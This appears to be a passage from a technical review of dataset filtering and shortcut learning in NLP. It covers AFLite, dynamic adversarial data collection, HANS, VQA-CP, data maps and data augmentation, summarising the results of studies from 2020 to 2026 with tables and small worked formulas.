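Filtering was the best method on NLI and the worst on the other two tasks. The NLI result adds little to Le Bras and colleagues' earlier finding, because the HANS scores for full and filtered training match theirs to the decimal and may not come from new training runs. The other two tasks do provide new evidence, and on both, filtering also lowered accuracy on held-out data from the original source, from 63.8 to 49.6 for question answering and from 98.4 to 95.3 for digits.

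Removing 90% of the data would probably hurt a model however the researchers chose what to keep. Gokhale and colleagues controlled for this only with digits, where they trained on random and filtered subsets of equal size, starting at 10% of the images. The random subsets gave better out-of-distribution accuracy than the filtered ones. They ran no such control for question answering, so the 11.5-point drop there combines the effects of selection and of having less data.

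A demonstration with points in a plane suggests how selection can worsen results. One fifth of the points sat in two clusters whose position revealed the label. AFLite removed those clusters, as intended, but it also removed points from whole sectors of the plane. A linear classifier trained on the remaining points did worse on new data than one trained on the full set.

### Does it help to keep going?

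Supporters of adversarial data collection have replied that one round is too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of NLI data collection on ten paragraphs. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, a second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses. At least three other workers checked each label, and the researchers discarded hypotheses when too few workers agreed on the label.

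The final test was a set of about 1,000 hypotheses that NLI researchers had written about the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group was 84.4% accurate. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model was about 79% accurate. People scored 93.2%. With another model, ALBERT, the third group's advantage over ordinary data shrank to 2.7 points.

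The third group's hypotheses also used more distinct words and were less similar to one another, which counts against the worry that adversarial writers converge on a few odd tricks. A model given only the hypothesis predicted the label correctly 70% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary data.

This is good evidence for repeated collection, but not for filtering. Wallace and colleagues trained on the workers' failed attempts as well as the successful ones, so their data resemble the random sample in the randomised study. They had also trained their model on three large ordinary NLI datasets before the first round. The benefit was confined to the ten paragraphs. On HANS and on MNLI pairs from unfamiliar genres, all three final models did about as well as the starting model.

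Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analyse how much repeated rounds can reduce error. In their model, each round adds the latest classifier's mistakes to the training mixture, and each new classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the mixture it is trained on. If the starting data resemble the inputs of interest and a perfect classifier exists, a majority vote of three classifiers has an error rate on the order of ε². The first classifier's mistakes make up half of the second round's mixture, so the second classifier can be wrong on at most a fraction 2ε of them. The two are therefore both wrong on at most a fraction 2ε² of all inputs. Similar limits hold for the other pairs, and the vote fails only when at least two classifiers are wrong.

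More rounds may not improve on this. As the mixture accumulates mistakes from more classifiers, each earlier set becomes a smaller part of it, so a new classifier can get those examples wrong again while staying within ε. Shirali and colleagues prove that progress stalls at this level for some data distributions, and they saw similar stalling in simulations on two popular datasets.

Wrong labels add to the problem because they make up a larger share of the collected "errors" as the model improves. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and the model disagrees with all of them. If it also makes real mistakes on 10% of inputs, bad labels account for 2 of every 12 apparent errors. Once its real mistakes fall to 1%, bad labels account for 2 of every 3. Checking the labels therefore becomes more important with each round.

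These experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used models with only a few hundred million parameters. In their 2025 experiment with GPT-4o-mini, Stacey and colleagues found a much smaller drop in performance on easier inputs, but they left at least 85% of the training data unchanged.

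## How a filtered set can teach the opposite shortcut or a new one

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples with two equally common labels, and a shortcut gives the right answer on 900 of them. If the shortcut serves as the reference model, a filter that keeps only its mistakes leaves 100 examples. The correct label in each is the opposite of the one the shortcut gives, so a model can fit the filtered set perfectly by reversing the shortcut.

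The intended rule and the reversed shortcut both fit the filtered set perfectly. Before filtering, the intended rule got 100 more examples right than the original shortcut did, so in this respect the filter has made the training data worse.

On the original distribution, the reversed rule gets the 100 conflicting examples right and the 900 agreeing ones wrong, so it scores 10%. All its errors are on examples that the original shortcut could solve.

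The effect is weaker with more labels. With three, knowing that the shortcut is wrong still leaves two possible answers. A model that used only this knowledge would have to guess between them, and would get about half of the filtered examples right and 5% of the original ones.

### How many agreeing examples cancel the shortcut

A filter can avoid the reversal by keeping some of the agreeing examples. Suppose there are *k* equally common labels and the shortcut has accuracy *p*. The filter keeps every conflicting example and a random share *a* of the agreeing ones. Among the examples where the shortcut gives a particular answer, the remaining amounts are in these proportions:

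- *pa* for the label the shortcut gives;
- (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1) for each of the other labels.

The shortcut carries no information about the label when these amounts are equal, which happens at

*a* = (1 − *p*) / ((*k* − 1)*p*).

For *p* = 0.9, this is 1/9 with two labels and 1/18 with three. In the example with 1,000 cases and two labels, the filter should keep 100 of the 900 agreeing examples. With three labels it should keep 50, because the 100 conflicting examples are split evenly between the other two labels.

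The table shows what happens on either side of this point with two labels.

| Agreeing examples kept | Shortcut's accuracy on the filtered set | Best rule that uses only the shortcut | That rule's accuracy on the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90% | follow it | 90% |
| 300 | 75% | follow it | 90% |
| 100 | 50% | guess | 50% |
| 30 | 23% | reverse it | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | reverse it | 10% |

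The formula assumes that the shortcut is equally accurate for every label and that its mistakes are spread evenly across the other labels. It also requires *p* to be at least 1/*k*, since otherwise the share would exceed one.

Real shortcuts are less symmetrical. Zhang and Pavlick counted 2,380 MNLI pairs with full word overlap, of which 69 are neutral and 172 are contradictions, so removing entailment pairs alone can't balance the three labels. Full balance would leave 69 pairs of each label, or 207 in total.

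A fixed filter can't find the balance point by itself, because its reference model never changes. AFLite, designed by Le Bras and colleagues, retrains its classifiers every round, so it can detect a reversed pattern and remove some of the conflicting examples if the stored features represent the shortcut in a form a linear classifier can use.

### When training selects the shortcut, and when the shortcut fails

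A model trained on a set that favours the reversed rule may not learn that rule, and a model that has learned a shortcut may not fail on every test. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, derives separate conditions for learning a shortcut and for failing a test. In Li's model, each input has two signals, each pointing to one of two labels. The *invariant signal* is equally reliable everywhere, while the reliability of the *shortcut signal* depends on where the data come from. Li measures each signal's reliability by its correlation with the label, which is 1 for a signal that is always right, 0 for one that is right half the time and −1 for one that is always wrong.

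Let γ be the correlation of the invariant signal, ρ<sub>train</sub> that of the shortcut in training and ρ<sub>test</sub> that of the shortcut at test time. For a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, Li proves that:

- training selects the shortcut if ρ<sub>train</sub> > γ;
- the selected shortcut then does worse than the invariant signal if ρ<sub>test</sub> < γ, with an error rate higher by (γ − ρ<sub>test</sub>)/2;
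- it does worse than chance if ρ<sub>test</sub> < 0.

In Li's numerical example, γ is 0.55 and ρ<sub>train</sub> is 0.80, so the invariant signal is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. Training therefore selects the shortcut. On a test source with a correlation of 0.70, the shortcut is still more accurate than the invariant signal, at 85%. On a source with a correlation of −0.30, its accuracy is only 35%.

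Li doesn't study filtering, but the same equations apply to it. Keeping only the conflicting examples changes ρ<sub>train</sub> from 0.80 to −1 and leaves γ at 0.55, because the two signals make their errors independently. The classifier then reverses the shortcut. Keeping a ninth of the agreeing examples as well brings ρ<sub>train</sub> to zero, and the classifier follows the invariant signal. The resulting accuracies are:

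| Test data | Trained on everything | Trained on conflicting examples only | Trained on conflicting examples and 1/9 of agreeing ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training (ρ = 0.80) | 90% | 10% | 77.5% |
| Shortcut slightly weaker (ρ = 0.70) | 85% | 15% | 77.5% |
| Shortcut misleading (ρ = −0.30) | 35% | 65% | 77.5% |

On the misleading source, filtering raises accuracy from 35% to 65%, although the classifier still doesn't use the invariant signal. A researcher who tested only on that source would conclude that filtering had worked.

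The balance doesn't have to be exact. In this example, the classifier follows the invariant signal whenever the filter keeps between about 3% and 38% of the agreeing examples. The range depends on γ, which nobody knows for a real dataset.

Li shows that when the invariant signal is always right, a shortcut with a positive correlation below 1 in training gets some weight, but never enough to change an answer. In a fully filtered set, though, the shortcut is always wrong, so its weight is equal and opposite to the invariant signal's. On examples where the two signals agree, they cancel out and the classifier has to guess. Keeping a few of these examples in the training set breaks the tie in favour of the invariant signal.

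The model has only two signals of equal size, with independent errors. A real reference model probably uses some of the intended rule too, so the examples it gets wrong will include many where the invariant signal is weak.

### Evidence from added HANS examples

An experiment by McCoy and colleagues comes closest to showing this reversal in a language model. They added 30,000 new pairs to MNLI, half entailment and half non-entailment, built from the same 30 templates as HANS. BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100% on both halves of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. Two of the older models lost accuracy on MNLI, one by 6.4 points.

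BERT might simply have memorised the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, leaving out six templates each time and testing on those six. On average across the templates, accuracy on conflicting examples rose from 12% with MNLI alone to 56%, so BERT had learned something that carried over to new kinds of sentence. But accuracy on agreeing examples fell from 98% to 73%. Ten of the 15 agreeing templates stayed at 94% or higher, while the other five fell below 50%. Some of the results were:

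| Template left out of training | Kind | MNLI alone | MNLI plus other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, entailed | agreeing | 100% | 0% |
| Clause after "because" or a similar word | agreeing | 100% | 3% |
| Noun with an adjective | agreeing | 100% | 100% |
| Passive, not entailed | conflicting | 0% | 0% |
| Subject and object swapped | conflicting | 0% | 100% |

The two passive results came from separate runs, each with only one kind of passive in the added data. In both runs, BERT gave the missing kind the label of the included kind, so it mislabeled entailed passives in one run and non-entailed passives in the other.

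This experiment added template sentences rather than filtering existing data, and templates make such rules unusually easy to learn. The added pairs were nearly balanced overall, with at most a few more templates of one label than the other. The imbalance that mattered was among passive sentences. A filter could produce the same imbalance if its reference model did well on entailed passives and badly on non-entailed ones.

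The added pairs also helped BERT on an outside test of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short pairs and from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on entailed pairs stayed at 100%, so the shortcut did not reverse on this test.

### A test that rewards the reversed rule

VQA-CP, a popular test of questions about images, divides its data so that common answers to a type of question in training are rare at test time. If the answer to most training questions that begin with "Is there a" is "yes", the answer to most of the corresponding test questions may be "no". Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that rules that reversed the training pattern could beat published methods on this test.

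They tried two methods that simply exploit this design. One ignores the image and guesses at random, choosing an answer more often the rarer it was in training for that type of question. The other takes an ordinary trained model and always rejects its preferred answer. On yes/no questions the results were:

| Method | Held-out questions from the training distribution | VQA-CP test questions |
|---|---|---|
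| Guess in proportion to training frequency | 70% | 26% |
| Guess in inverse proportion | 55% | 83% |
| Ordinary trained model | 79% | 43% |
| Same model, top answer rejected | 44% | 82% |

Teney and colleagues argue that many methods designed for VQA-CP benefited from the same reversal, often because researchers had used the test set to choose settings. The usual check on ordinary questions didn't reveal this, because researchers first retrained their models on data with more balanced answers. Without skewed answers to reverse, most of the loss in accuracy disappeared. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both ordinary questions and the reversed test set.

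Penalising a model for giving the correct answer when it sees a random image raised accuracy on open-ended questions from 44.0% to 46.0% on the VQA-CP test, but lowered it from 55.7% to 53.4% on held-out questions. The gain on the VQA-CP test is a real improvement, because open-ended questions have many possible answers and the model can't get a high score by reversing one common answer.

### When another shortcut takes over

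Even a filter that balances one shortcut perfectly may leave others. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six tasks to test how training a model to avoid one shortcut affects its use of a second. In one task, the model had to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". The known shortcut was the choice of verb, since "like" tended to go with one label and "love" with the other. The hidden shortcut was whether the two sentences started with the same phrase.

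They trained BERT normally and with three methods that reduce the influence of examples the known shortcut can solve: example weighting, an ensemble with a biased model, and training for lower confidence. For each shortcut, they measured how often BERT's answer matched the label the shortcut predicted. A model that ignores the shortcut should match it about half the time.

All three methods greatly reduced BERT's use of the known shortcut. In 15 of the 18 combinations of task and method, however, its use of the hidden shortcut increased. The results for example weighting were:

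| Task | Match with hidden shortcut, ordinary training | Match with hidden shortcut, weighted training | Accuracy without shortcuts, ordinary → weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers of two lists | 53% | 59% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Compare sums of five numbers | 61% | 90% | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Check whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 69% | 99.5% | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Recognise synonyms | 75% | 99.9% | 67.6% → 67.1% |
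| Evaluate "and" and "or" | 64% | 90% | 100% → 99.7% |
| Resolve pronouns with common sense | 73% | 100% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

BERT switched almost completely to the hidden shortcut on the two tasks it hadn't learned. This would have looked like a success in a test for the known shortcut alone.

Ravichander and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the hidden shortcut, so BERT had no shortcut left once it was trained against the known one. This helped on the easiest number task, where example weighting raised accuracy from 87% to 96%. On the divisibility and common-sense tasks, accuracy stayed near 50%, so removing every shallow cue wasn't enough for BERT to learn the intended rule.

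The researchers also tested filtering on the synonym task by deleting all examples with the known shortcut. When they added wrong labels to the training data, the filtered model relied on the hidden shortcut more than models trained with any other method did. Without the deleted examples, the model could not learn the known shortcut, so the hidden one was the easiest pattern left.

### Why removing one shortcut can hurt some groups

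Two shortcuts can also correct each other's mistakes. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses this in a linear model that adds up the evidence from each signal. A signal that is right with probability *q* has strength ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The model is correct when the signals pointing to the right label have more total strength than those pointing to the wrong one.

Suppose the intended signal is right 88% of the time, shortcut A 95% and shortcut B 82%, which gives them strengths of about 2.0, 2.9 and 1.5. For examples where the intended signal is right, the table gives the strength for the correct label minus the strength against it. A positive number means a correct answer.

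| Group of examples | Both shortcuts available | B neutralised | A neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts right | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Only A wrong | 0.6 | −0.9 | 3.5 |
| Only B wrong | 3.4 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Both shortcuts wrong | −2.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

Neutralising B makes the model fail when only A is wrong, because the intended signal outweighed A only with B's help. The worst group's result still improves, from −2.4 to −0.9, and Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls in this model as researchers neutralise more shortcuts. If they neutralise A instead, the model gets all four groups right, because the intended signal is stronger than B.

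Alavi saw the same pattern in photographs of birds, where both the background and a watermark helped predict the type of bird. Randomly replacing the background during training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but it lowered accuracy on photographs where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising only the watermark lowered accuracy on photographs with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

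These edits make a shortcut uninformative without removing the rest of the example. Filtering offers less control, because deleting examples also removes all their other signals and can reverse the shortcut's correlation with the label instead of eliminating it.

### The limits of balancing every cue

One response is to balance many shortcuts at once. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried this with thousands of individual words. They searched for a single set of example weights that would, for every word, give each label the same total weight among the examples containing that word. In SNLI, 2,368 training pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. To balance "nobody" alone, each of those 13 would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction.

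The table shows how far, on average, the labels were from equal shares before and after weighting. QNLI is a dataset of questions paired with sentences, and QQP is a dataset of question pairs labeled as duplicates or not.

| Dataset | Single words | Random word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 → 4.0 points | 5.9 → 12.2 points |
| QNLI | 4.2 → 1.2 points | 13.4 → 17.3 points |
| QQP | 15.4 → 4.7 points | 21.5 → 22.4 points |
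| MNLI | 2.2 → 8.4 points | not reported |

Weighting made single words less informative in three of the four datasets, but it made word pairs more informative in those three. MNLI had little imbalance to start with, and weighting increased it.

Serrano and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the three improved datasets and compared its accuracy on test examples whose words appeared with their usual label and on those whose words appeared with an unusual one. On SNLI and QQP, the evidence that RoBERTa did better with the usual labels was weaker than before but still very strong (*p* ≤ 0.000012). On QNLI, they found no clear evidence of a difference after weighting. Small networks trained from scratch, which couldn't have learned the associations from other text, still showed these associations on all three datasets.

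The word pairs may explain this, since a model can recover an association with a single word from the pairs that contain it. Or a few heavily weighted exceptions may teach less than many varied examples. The weights may also have lost some of their influence as the models came to fit the training data. A *p*-value measures the strength of the evidence for a bias, not the size of the bias, so these results don't show how much weighting reduced it.

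Balancing word pairs as well would create a different problem. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate it with four training phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

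Balancing the pairs too would require every phrase to appear with both labels, including "very good" as negative. This would remove every shortcut, along with any information about what the phrases mean. More generally, if a dataset balances every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, a model can't learn anything from it about how text relates to labels.

No practical filter comes close to that extreme, and Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can improve generalisation. They leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the shortcuts while keeping enough of the intended signal, and whether a filter could find that level.

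Reif and Schwartz point out that the shortcuts left after partial balancing are subtler, so researchers have more trouble finding them and measuring their effect.

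## What easy examples contribute to training

Filtering can fail even when it leaves no reversed or substitute shortcut in the data. A model may need easy examples to learn the task at all, and removing them increases the share of wrong labels in the remaining data. Studying these effects requires a finer measure of difficulty than whether a reference model gets an example right.

### Data maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, measure how a model's prediction for each training example changes as training goes on. They train a model for *E* passes through the data. After each pass *e*, they record *p*<sub>*e*</sub>, the probability the model gives to the example's official label. The example's *confidence* is the average of these probabilities, and its *variability* is their standard deviation:

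μ = (1/*E*) Σ *p*<sub>*e*</sub>

σ = √( (1/*E*) Σ (*p*<sub>*e*</sub> − μ)² )

Three invented examples show the patterns over six passes:

| Region | Probability of the official label after each pass | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.04, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

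A data map plots each example by the model's average confidence in the correct label during training and by how much that confidence varies. In the datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped with RoBERTa-large, most examples were in the easy region, where confidence is high and varies little. Examples with high variability are called "ambiguous", though people may find them clear. On SNLI, annotators disagreed more often about pairs on which the model had low confidence, but once confidence is known, variability adds little to predicting whether people agree.

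### Training on one region at a time

Swayamdipta and colleagues then trained new models on thirds of WinoGrande selected in different ways. To test the models outside WinoGrande, they used the Winograd Schema Challenge, the older set of questions on which WinoGrande was modelled. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |
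| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third chosen by AFLite | 76.8% | 86.6% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the ambiguous third scored 1.6 points higher on the outside test than training on the full dataset, but that test has only 424 questions, so the difference is about seven questions. The same pattern appears on other datasets, which is better evidence. The next table includes QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and Adversarial SQuAD, which adds distracting sentences to the passages. The SNLI and Diagnostics figures are the best of three runs, and the other two columns are averages.

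| Training data | SNLI | NLI Diagnostics, after SNLI | QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD, after QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.0% | 61.8% | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% | 92.7% | 78.3% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 91.8% | 62.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2% | 63.5% | 93.8% | 83.9% |

Training on the hardest third of SNLI barely changed accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs, but BERT fell from 91% to 71% or less when He and colleagues kept only the pairs that a limited classifier got wrong. The difference probably comes from how much each filter keeps. RoBERTa gets about 92% of SNLI test pairs right, so if the training pairs are similar, it gets fewer than a tenth of them wrong. The hardest third must then consist mostly of pairs that RoBERTa eventually gets right, including many on which a shortcut works.

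### Training failures on small ambiguous sets

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on smaller and smaller sets of the most ambiguous WinoGrande questions. The model did well on both tests when trained on at least 25% of the data, but performed at chance with 17% or less, even after they restarted training several times.

The failure at 17% of WinoGrande depended on which questions were in the set. Large models often fail to train on small datasets, but this set still had almost 7,000 questions, and RoBERTa learned from random sets of the same size. It failed on random sets only when they shrank to 1% of the data.

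Replacing about 700 of those questions, a tenth of the set, with easy ones was enough to make training work. RoBERTa then scored higher on WinoGrande than it did after training on a random set of the same size, but on the outside test it scored the same or lower. Accuracy fell again when too many of the questions were easy. Swayamdipta and colleagues leave the best mixture as an open problem.

These results don't establish why easy examples help. One possibility is that early in training, ambiguous examples push the model's parameters in conflicting directions, while easy ones push them consistently enough for the model to find a first workable rule. That rule may well be a shortcut, which would fit the weaker results on the outside test.

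### Wrong labels among the hard examples

A model that has learned the task gives a low probability to a wrong label, so mislabelled examples look hard. Swayamdipta and colleagues confirmed this by flipping the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande training questions, all chosen from the easy region. When they retrained RoBERTa, its confidence on the flipped questions dropped.

They next trained a simple classifier to recognise flipped labels from confidence alone and ran it on the original data. It flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 pairs, but only 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 questions, whose labels had been checked more carefully. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the official labels. They judged 76% of the flagged SNLI pairs to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the unflagged pairs. The figures for WinoGrande were 67% and 13%.

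A short calculation shows how a low error rate grows under filtering. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples with two possible labels, and 2% of the labels are wrong. The reference model predicts the true label with accuracy *a*, whether or not the official label is correct, and the filter keeps every example on which the model disagrees with the official label. If *e* is the error rate of the labels, the mislabelled share of the filtered set is

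*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

| Reference model's accuracy | Correctly labelled examples kept | Mislabelled examples kept | Mislabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,960 | 160 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 980 | 180 | 15.5% |
| 95% | 490 | 190 | 28% |
| 98% | 196 | 196 | 50% |

As in repeated rounds of adversarial data collection, a better reference model increases the share of mislabelled examples among those the filter keeps. Once the model is as accurate as the labels, that share reaches half.

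A filter that keeps a fixed third of the data is much safer, because even if all 200 mislabelled examples ended up in that third, they would make up only 6% of it. This may be why the hard-to-learn third of SNLI was still good training data, even though about three quarters of the most suspicious pairs had bad labels.

Data without labelling errors offer a useful comparison. In *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023) used two computer-generated datasets, CFQ and COGS. In both, a model translates sentences into a formal language, and the test sentences combine familiar parts in new ways. The researchers trained transformers from scratch and measured a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct output symbols.

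| Training data | CFQ | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 38.7% | 42.5% |
| Random third | 34.0% | 18.7% |
| Easy-to-learn third | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Ambiguous third | 17.7% | 3.3% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 36.6% | 53.5% |

Here, training on the hard-to-learn third worked far better than training on the ambiguous third, the reverse of the usual order in the crowdsourced datasets. Clean labels are a likely reason, but not the only one, since these models also had no pretraining and the task was different. The COGS scores also vary a lot, with standard deviations of about 7 points for both the hard-to-learn third and the full data.

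These models did not need easy examples either. When İnce and colleagues trained on half of the data instead of a third, models trained only on hard examples scored 47.5% on COGS, and models trained on a mixture of hard and easy ones scored 40.8%. On CFQ, the mixture was better under two of their three confidence measures and worse under the third.

### Easy examples first, then hard ones

Models trained on MNLI seemed to need easy examples. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, used data maps to choose MNLI training pairs and then tested the models on HANS. Training only on ambiguous and hard pairs didn't improve performance, so they trained each model on the easiest 25% of pairs for two passes before moving on to hard or ambiguous ones.

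With this schedule, RoBERTa-large reached good accuracy on both MNLI and HANS after training on hard pairs that made up about 25% of the data, but its HANS performance collapsed when the researchers added another 13% of the data. They found no subset that worked for BERT-base, even though they built a separate data map for it. When trained on ambiguous pairs, RoBERTa began to do well on HANS at 5% of the data, but its HANS performance fell again before its MNLI accuracy reached 60%.

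Bhargava and colleagues suggest that MNLI has so few pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut that a suitable subset is hard to find reliably.

Ordinary training on all of MNLI competed well with methods for removing shortcuts. RoBERTa-large scored 80% to 82% on HANS this way, depending on which of two training programs was used. BERT-base averaged 54% with one program and 69% with the other, a bigger difference than most methods for removing shortcuts made. Longer training also improved HANS scores while hardly changing MNLI scores in the larger models. Earlier work traced this improvement to the few HANS-like pairs in MNLI, which take longer to learn. A model that trains for long enough can therefore learn from rare examples that conflict with the shortcut, even if the easy examples stay in the training data.

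### How many conflicting examples are enough

If easy examples are worth keeping, one alternative is to add examples that conflict with the shortcut until the model drops it. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) used sequences of ten numbers to study how many such examples this takes. The shortcut was to answer 1 whenever the number 2 appeared. The correct answer depended on an intended feature, such as whether the first and last numbers were equal.

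They started with 200,000 agreeing examples, half with both features and half with neither. They then added up to 100,000 of each of two kinds of conflicting example:

- sequences with a 2 but without the intended feature, where the answer is 0;
- sequences with the intended feature but without a 2, where the answer is 1.

The number of examples needed depended heavily on how hard the intended feature was to detect. When the feature was that the sequence contained a 1, the small recurrent network learned the intended rule with just one example of the first kind for every 10,000 that had both features. When the feature was a pair of identical neighbouring numbers, having as many examples of the first kind as examples with both features wasn't enough. The network stopped relying on the 2, but it used the intended feature properly only if the training set also had many examples of the second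 kind.

Small additions could do harm. The table shows the general pattern as Jha and colleagues added examples that had the intended feature without a 2:

| Test sequences | Correct answer | Accuracy with none added | Up to about 2,000 added | More than that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 1 | high | rises | rises |
| Neither feature | 0 | high | flat or falls | rises |
| Only the 2 | 0 | low | flat or falls | rises |
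| Only the intended feature | 1 | low | rises | rises |

The network had been answering 0 when there was no 2. Once the added examples made up about 1% of the training data, it began to answer 1 instead. It had replaced one shallow rule with another, and its accuracy fell on sequences with neither feature, which are agreeing examples that the old shortcut got right. A test of only sequences like the added ones would have shown steady improvement.

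When one of the two kinds of conflicting example was almost absent, adding more of the other had no effect on the errors that the scarce kind would have corrected. This matters for NLI because templates can easily produce pairs with high word overlap and no entailment, while people usually have to write the entailed pairs with little overlap.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured how hard each feature is to extract by its minimum description length. This is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values using a model that learns to predict them during transmission. A feature that the model learns quickly takes few bits. In number sequences like those of the earlier study, the shortcut took about 400 bits. Among the intended features, detecting a 1 took 290 bits, and the others took between 176,000 and 398,000.

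In these experiments, conflicting examples replaced some of the 200,000 original ones. For the feature that was as easy as the shortcut, 200 conflicting examples (0.1% of the data) were enough to bring the error rate to zero. When the feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network failed to learn that this feature alone determines the answer, even when conflicting examples made up a large part of the data.

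Lovering and colleagues found the same relationship when they fine-tuned pretrained language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer examples that contradicted the shortcut the models needed. This may help explain why BERT fails on HANS. Word overlap may be much easier to extract than who did what to whom, and less than 0.1% of MNLI pairs contradict the overlap shortcut.

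Adding examples also makes the training set larger. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, kept the set's size fixed, so each conflicting example replaced an agreeing one, as happens when a filter becomes stricter. They trained BERT on 5,000 questions from SQuAD or 4,000 from RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, and looked for the mixture at which the model did equally well on both kinds of example.

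| Shortcut | Dataset | Share of conflicting examples at which scores were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the answer in the first sentence | SQuAD | 70% |
| Use a word that is associated with right or wrong options | RACE | 80% |
| Choose the option with the most word overlap | RACE | 90% |

Beyond these points, accuracy on the agreeing examples fell. This is direct evidence from real questions that too many conflicting examples in a training set can lower a model's accuracy on easier inputs.

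However, equal scores don't prove that BERT had dropped the shortcut. RACE questions have four options, so by the balancing formula, the overlap shortcut becomes uninformative when 75% of examples conflict with it, but the scores didn't become equal until 90% did. Questions whose answer overlaps with the passage may be easier even for a model that follows the intended rule. If so, raising the share of conflicting examples until the scores match could train the model to discount useful evidence.

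This could also explain why Shinoda and colleagues found that shortcuts that are easier to learn needed a smaller share of conflicting examples, even though Lovering and colleagues' results suggest they should need more. For two shortcuts that were harder to learn, matching words in the question and matching the type of answer, agreeing examples stayed easier than conflicting ones at almost every mixture. But a careful reader also uses both kinds of matching to find an answer.

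### When a strong shortcut helps

Agreeing examples can sometimes help a model abandon the shortcut they support. In Chou and Hoang's 2026 odd-or-even experiments, the shortcut was to check only the largest of the five integers. The table shows how many of 30 runs learned the intended rule. They counted a run as having learned it if the model got all 2,048 conflicting test examples right at some recorded point in training. An attention head is a component that determines which parts of the input to combine.

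| Model | 50% agreeing | 70% agreeing | 90% agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

At 90%, both the one-layer and two-layer models learned the shortcut first, with nearly perfect accuracy on agreeing examples and close to zero on conflicting ones. Almost all the one-layer models remained that way for the full 15,000 passes through the data. Many two-layer models later improved on conflicting examples, some after a few hundred passes and others after more than 10,000. These models kept their accuracy on agreeing examples, which averaged 99% at the end.

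Chou and Hoang call their explanation *shortcut saturation*, because agreeing examples hardly change the model once the shortcut fits them. At the end of training with 90% agreeing examples, conflicting examples produced a gradient 8.8 times as large as agreeing ones did in the one-layer, one-head model, and 16.8 times as large in the two-layer, two-head model.

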